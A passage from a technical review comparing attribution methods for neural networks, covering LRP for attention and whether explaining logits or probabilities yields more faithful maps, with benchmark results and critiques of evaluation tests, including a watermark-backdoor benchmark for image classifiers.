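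On the short texts, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP; on the reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. Skipping the softmax in the middle and later layers helped most. But when the researchers instead removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better on the short texts (0.83 to 0.79), while CP-LRP did better on the reviews (6.75 to 6.36).

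The comparison doesn't isolate the softmax rule, because CP-LRP also drops the equal split of relevance between attention weights and values. Splitting relevance equally makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. If a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4, and the product has a relevance of 24, multiplying 2 and 3 first gives them 6 each and gives 4 the remaining 12. Multiplying 3 and 4 first gives them 6 each and gives 2 the remaining 12. Masking one token at a time is also an imperfect standard, since it gives little credit to tokens that carry the same information as each other.

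*Layer-wise Target Propagation* sends credit through the attention softmax. By default, half of a head's credit goes through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys, the same split as in AttnLRP. Its main tests use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to complete factual statements (Known 1000), answer questions about a passage (SQuAD v2.0) and judge the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb).

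The tests replace token embeddings with zeros and record the probability of the correct next token. The disruption test removes the highest-ranked tokens, so the probability should fall. The recovery test keeps only those tokens, so the probability should stay high. The score is the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve.

| | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
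| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| attention weights, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| attention weights, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |

The method is clearly the best on the film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many tokens. On SQuAD v2.0, where the answer is usually in one place, averaging the attention weights does almost as well.

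A second test ranks attention heads and neurons. The method scored 123.5 on Known 1000, compared with 92.8 for ranking heads by the size of their activations. On indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the method scored 86.9 and ranking by activation size scored 92.9. With only a tiny fraction of the components restored, the probability of the correct name rose above 140% of its original value, then fell as components that opposed the answer were restored. The paper attributes part of this fall to the method's explaining a logit, which gives components no credit for suppressing competing names.

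The same paper compares its ranking of all 1,024 heads on this task with exact activation patching. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads are the same. This supports the attributions as a whole, including the parts that pass through queries and keys.

None of these comparisons tests the softmax rule separately. They include neither AttnLRP nor CP-LRP, so the advantage over integrated gradients could come from how the method handles normalisation layers and products, which mattered more in GIM than the softmax temperature did. The closest evidence comes from varying how credit is split between the paths that carry content, such as the values, and the paths that control its flow, such as the queries and keys. Attributions to input tokens were best with 50% to 70% of the credit on the content paths, while attributions to heads and neurons were best with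 about 20%. This suggests that credit for where a head attends is useful, especially for ranking components, but the control paths also include the feed-forward gates, which have no softmax.

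## Tests of logit-based and probability-based attributions

Most experiments that compare logits with probabilities as the quantity to explain use image classifiers. The older ones show clearly that including the other classes changes an attribution map. They are less useful for choosing between logits and probabilities, because they usually evaluate a map by its effect on the probability, which favors maps that explain the probability.

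### Masking the most relevant patch

In 2019, Iwana and colleagues tested Softmax-Gradient LRP on VGG16, a 2014 network that labelled 69.63% of ImageNet images correctly. They compared it with plain LRP, Contrastive LRP, random points and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines a Grad-CAM map with a finer map of individual pixels.

The main test of Softmax-Gradient LRP came from Gu and colleagues. It finds the pixel with the most relevance for a class, covers a square 1 to 9 pixels wide around it with average values from the dataset, and measures how far the class's probability falls. For the correct class, Softmax-Gradient LRP lowered the probability more than the other two LRP methods at every size, but Guided Grad-CAM lowered it slightly more than Softmax-Gradient LRP for squares at least 5 pixels wide.

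A method could do well on this test just by finding the most conspicuous object, which usually belongs to the correct class. Iwana and colleagues therefore repeated the test for the class with the second highest probability. Softmax-Gradient LRP now came first at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind Contrastive LRP. With plain LRP, covering the patch raised the class's probability, as did covering a random patch. Plain LRP's highest point was probably on the main object, so the patch covered evidence for a competing class.

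Even the largest square covers only 81 of about 50,000 pixels, so the test measures only where a map peaks.

The Pointing Game covers more of the map and doesn't use the network's output. It keeps a given share of the positive pixels, starting with the strongest, and counts how many fall inside a box people drew around the object. Softmax-Gradient LRP did better than the other LRP methods. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate than Softmax-Gradient LRP until the share reached 67%. Beyond that, Softmax-Gradient LRP was more accurate because it had fewer weakly relevant pixels outside the box.

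Iwana and colleagues also show that their maps were poor when the object filled the whole image or was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce on a dish. They blame the second failure on other classes overwhelming the target, and Contrastive LRP had the same problem. Both methods start with as much negative relevance as positive and set negative results to zero at the end, so a small object can easily disappear.

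### Nudging pixels towards a class

Wang and Wang ran a larger test in 2022, with nine networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They slightly raised or lowered every pixel's value, following the sign of its attribution for the target class, in 1, 2 or 10 steps. They compared the logit's gradient with its mean, max and weighted contrasts. Weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy the most. Changes in the logit didn't match changes in probability or accuracy.

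For small changes, the mathematics guarantees this result. Suppose that each pixel can move by at most ε. The probability then changes by approximately

sum over pixels i of (change in pixel i) × (derivative of p_t with respect to pixel i).

This sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. The weighted contrast is the probability's gradient divided by a positive number, so it has the same signs. No other map can therefore raise the probability more. By the same argument, no map can raise the logit more than the logit's own gradient does.

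In the running example, suppose the target is class 2, whose probability is 0.114, and each unit's activation can change by up to 0.1. Only unit B feeds class 2's logit, so following the logit's gradient means raising only B. This adds 0.2 to class 2's logit, but also to class 1's, so the probability only reaches 0.115. Following the weighted contrast means lowering A as well, which raises the probability to 0.125 with the same 0.2 increase in class 2's logit.

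The experiment therefore shows clearly that a higher logit need not mean a higher probability, but it could hardly have favoured the logit's gradient.

Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test. The weighted and max contrasts raised the probability and accuracy, while the logit's gradient and the mean contrast raised the logit. They first had to correct the published method, which was meant to keep each pixel x close to its original value. Wang and Wang had printed the lower and upper limits as min(x - ε, 0) and max(x + ε, 1), which allow a pixel of 0.5 to take any value from 0 to 1. The correct limits are max(x - ε, 0) and min(x + ε, 1). The formula also had an indexing error, and Eriksson and colleagues learned from Wang and Wang that ε was 0.003, not the published 0.001.

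### Keeping only the regions that support a class

Wang and Wang's other main test used five datasets of similar classes and a VGG-16 network adapted to each. They kept only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they blurred the regions that a map marked as negative and left the positive ones unblurred. They then measured that class's share of the two classes' combined probability.

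The table gives the average share of the second most likely class, computed using Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. Eriksson and colleagues reproduced only the results for the birds. They blurred the same number of pixels for both maps so that a difference in the amount of blurring would not favor either one.

| | before blurring | logit map | weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
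| birds (reproduction) | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 |
| food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 |
| flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 |
| cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 |

The logit maps seem to work, though less well than weighted contrast, when the positive regions are kept and the negative ones blurred, but they gave the wrong result when the reproduction did the reverse. Keeping the negative regions and blurring the positive ones should lower the share, which fell from 0.288 to 0.199 with weighted contrast but rose to 0.402 with the logit map.

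With the logit map, the second species' share rose whichever regions were kept, probably because blurring any part of a bird hides details that distinguish the two species, which moves the share towards one half. A random map would show how large this effect is, but neither study's table includes one. The effect can't explain the 0.759 for weighted contrast, which is well above one half.

The advantage of weighted contrast depends on the top class having a close rival. In bird photographs where the second class had a probability below 0.1, the top class's share started at 0.985. Keeping the positive regions left it at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with weighted contrast. The methods still differed when the negative regions were kept, with a share of 0.442 for the logit map and 0.351 for weighted contrast.

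Eriksson and colleagues' heatmaps did not look like the published ones. They had much larger negative areas, and the logit maps were more negative than positive in every image the team selected, although Wang and Wang had described such maps as mostly positive. The team suspects that Wang and Wang plotted their maps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe how they did it. The team also tried Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, and most of those maps seemed unrelated to the image.

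### When the score favours the explained quantity

Eriksson and colleagues object that all of Wang and Wang's numerical results use the class probability to judge the maps. They call the results "very expected", because a method that explains the probability should do better on such a test than the same method applied to the logit. This is clearest in the pixel-nudging test. The blurring test makes much larger changes, so the gradient doesn't guarantee its outcome, but scoring by probability still favours probability-based maps.

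The problem isn't specific to softmax. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a test of whether an explanation matches a model measures the model only through a chosen score, such as the predicted class's probability or logit. They prove that three existing tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even with the same score. They conclude that the choice of test needs its own justification, based on what the explanation is for.

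*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions from text, compares Shapley values computed for the log-odds with Shapley values computed for the probability. Across four models, the log-odds version did significantly better when the audit measured the effect of removing words in log-odds (adjusted p = 0.004), but there was no detectable difference when it measured the effect in probability (adjusted p = 0.606). On one task, though, the log-odds version was the best of five methods by both measures.

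Scoring with logits wouldn't be neutral either. *Every Component Is a Lookup* records probabilities in its tests on language models because a change in a logit may be mostly a shift shared by the whole vocabulary. A test that used the logit would score a map higher for ranking unit C first, even though C has no effect on the prediction.

Probabilities saturate in tests just as they do in gradients. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) warns that when a model is extremely confident, removing even important features barely changes its output, so the paper's fidelity score provides little information. The paper also interprets a high score as a sign that the top features matter, even though the score is one minus the relative change in output and is therefore highest when removing those features changes nothing.

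A more independent test would identify some features the network uses without relying on an attribution method, then score each map by whether it highlights them. It would vary only the quantity being explained, keeping the attribution method and any later processing the same. It would also avoid images unlike the training images, because heavy blurring can change a prediction for reasons unrelated to the map.

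Retraining deals with the last problem. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* includes a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels from a dataset and trains a new network on what is left. If accuracy falls sharply, the pixels were informative. But the test measures what a new network can learn from the data, and the original network may have relied on something else.

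### Boxes around objects and separate sigmoid outputs

Hand-drawn bounding boxes don't depend on the model's output, but they only show where the object is, and the network may have recognised it from the background. Wang and Wang also note this, and conclude that logit maps are better at locating objects while probability maps are better at showing what separates the classes. We should expect this difference, because two similar birds share most of their features, and contrasting the classes removes the shared ones. A box test can therefore favour logit maps even if probability maps describe the decision more accurately.

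Oh and Noh used bounding boxes to test the sigmoid layers they trained alongside an existing softmax classifier. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images for which the predicted class was right and the box derived from the heatmap overlapped the true box by at least half. CAM is a simpler predecessor of Grad-CAM that takes its weights directly from the last layer.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
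|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, softmax layers | 43.13 | 47.69 | 42.16 |
| CAM, sigmoid layers | 43.14 | 49.44 | 44.11 |
| Grad-CAM, softmax layers | 37.04 | 41.14 | 34.57 |
| Grad-CAM, sigmoid layers | 44.68 | 40.34 | 33.72 |

The only large improvement was for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, and Grad-CAM did slightly worse with sigmoid layers on the other two networks. If shift invariance seriously distorted ordinary heatmaps, we would expect more consistent gains.

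A second test multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured how far the predicted class's score fell. For Grad-CAM on photographs of cars, the average fall shrank from 56.1% to 10.0% with VGG-16 and from 29.5% to 3.7% with ResNet-50. For CAM on the same photographs with VGG-16, it grew from 31.5% to 43.6%. This is the largest reversal in the results, but the paper's discussion mentions only smaller ones.

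Maps that hide little of the image score well on this test. A heatmap with a value of 1 everywhere would leave the image unchanged and score perfectly. Oh and Noh report that their maps cover the whole object rather than only its most distinctive part, so some of the improvement may come from greater coverage. They also trained new layers and discarded negative weights. The results therefore don't show how much removing the common shift contributed, and neither version explains a softmax probability.

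### A benchmark with a planted answer

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) come closer to an independent test in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. For their benchmark, BackX, they train a network to respond to a planted pattern, so they know what caused its prediction.

A faint watermark is added to some of the training images, typically a tenth, and those images are relabeled as one target class. The trained network then puts nearly every watermarked image in that class, while its accuracy on ordinary images falls only slightly, for example from 94.3% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10.

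The researchers then use an attribution method to explain the target class for a watermarked image. They replace the highest-ranked pixels, as many as the watermark covers, with pixels from the original image. One measure is how often the network still predicts the target class, which should be rare if the attribution map found the watermark. The other is the share of the watermark's pixels that were replaced. Neither measure uses the size of a logit or a probability, and restoring the original pixels disturbs an image less than blurring it.

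The comparison covered CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. Which quantity worked better depended on the kind of method:

- Grad-CAM and FullGrad tended to do better when they explained probabilities.
- Integrated gradients and its variants did better with logits.
- For plain gradients and their close relatives, the results changed considerably between logits and probabilities, and neither removed the watermark's effect more reliably. Logits were better at locating the watermark's pixels.

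The last result may be partly due to absolute values, which Yang and colleagues use for the gradient methods because they improve those methods' scores. Apart from the planted class, the most probable class is often the image's true class. The gradient of the planted class's probability then assigns large negative values to features of the real object, and taking absolute values makes these features look as important as the watermark.

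The other two results are the opposite of what Lerma and Lucas recommend. Saturation scales the whole Grad-CAM map by one factor, so the vanishing gradients they worried about don't change the ranking of the pixels, apart from rounding. The contrast with rival classes can then help.

That is also why Lerma and Lucas saw almost no difference between Grad-CAM maps of probabilities and of log-probabilities. But the maps differed with RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of images. If the class's probability rises from 0.001 to nearly 1 along the series, the factor of 1 / p_t between the two gradients falls from 1,000 to about 1, so log-probabilities give the early images much more weight than probabilities do.

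For integrated gradients, the preference for logits may come partly from numerical error. Yang and colleagues used 50 steps for the standard method, but only 5 steps for each of 10 baselines in some variants. If a watermarked image has a probability close to one, most of the rise in probability along the path may occur between two steps. Repeating the comparison with more steps would show whether the preference remains.

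They also measured how far replacing the pixels moved the logits and the probabilities back towards their values for the original image. Within each dataset, the two measures agreed on whether the methods worked better when attributing the logit or the probability. The choice of score is therefore less likely to have produced these results, whereas it partly produced those in the audit of text models.

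### Why the gap narrows with more classes

The difference between explaining logits and explaining probabilities shrank as the number of classes increased. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax denominator, which sums more terms when there are more classes and so spreads the probability more evenly.

This isn't convincing for a network that almost always recognises the watermark. Training can raise the target's logit enough to outweigh any number of other classes, so having more classes doesn't necessarily make the probabilities more even.

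A better explanation may be that the rivals' gradients cancel. Ordinary training keeps the average of the logits' gradients close to zero, as we saw earlier. If it is exactly zero and the rivals share the remaining probability equally, their average gradient is -1 / (n - 1) times the target's. Subtracting it gives

contrast = (n / (n - 1)) × grad z_t,

so the logit and the probability produce the same map apart from its scale. With more classes, the remaining probability may be spread over more rivals, which would bring the maps closer to this case. But the three datasets also differ in their images, and the ImageNet network was larger. To isolate the effect of the number of classes, one would have to vary it while keeping the images and the network design the same.

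BackX also tested Wang and Wang's contrastive output. It did about as well as the preferred choice of logit or probability for FullGrad and the integration methods, but worse for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM result is puzzling because the preferred choice there was the probability. Without the final ReLU, explaining the probability gives the weighted contrast times a positive factor, so the two maps should select the same pixels. Rounding at very high confidence could make the maps differ, as could a difference in how the researchers implemented the contrast.

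A single watermark is also an easy case for both quantities, since it supports one class and resembles no other. Logit and probability attributions differ most on features that two likely classes share. One could test this by planting one mark that supports both classes, A and B, and another that supports only B. A logit map for B should then credit both marks, while a contrast between B and A should credit only the second mark.
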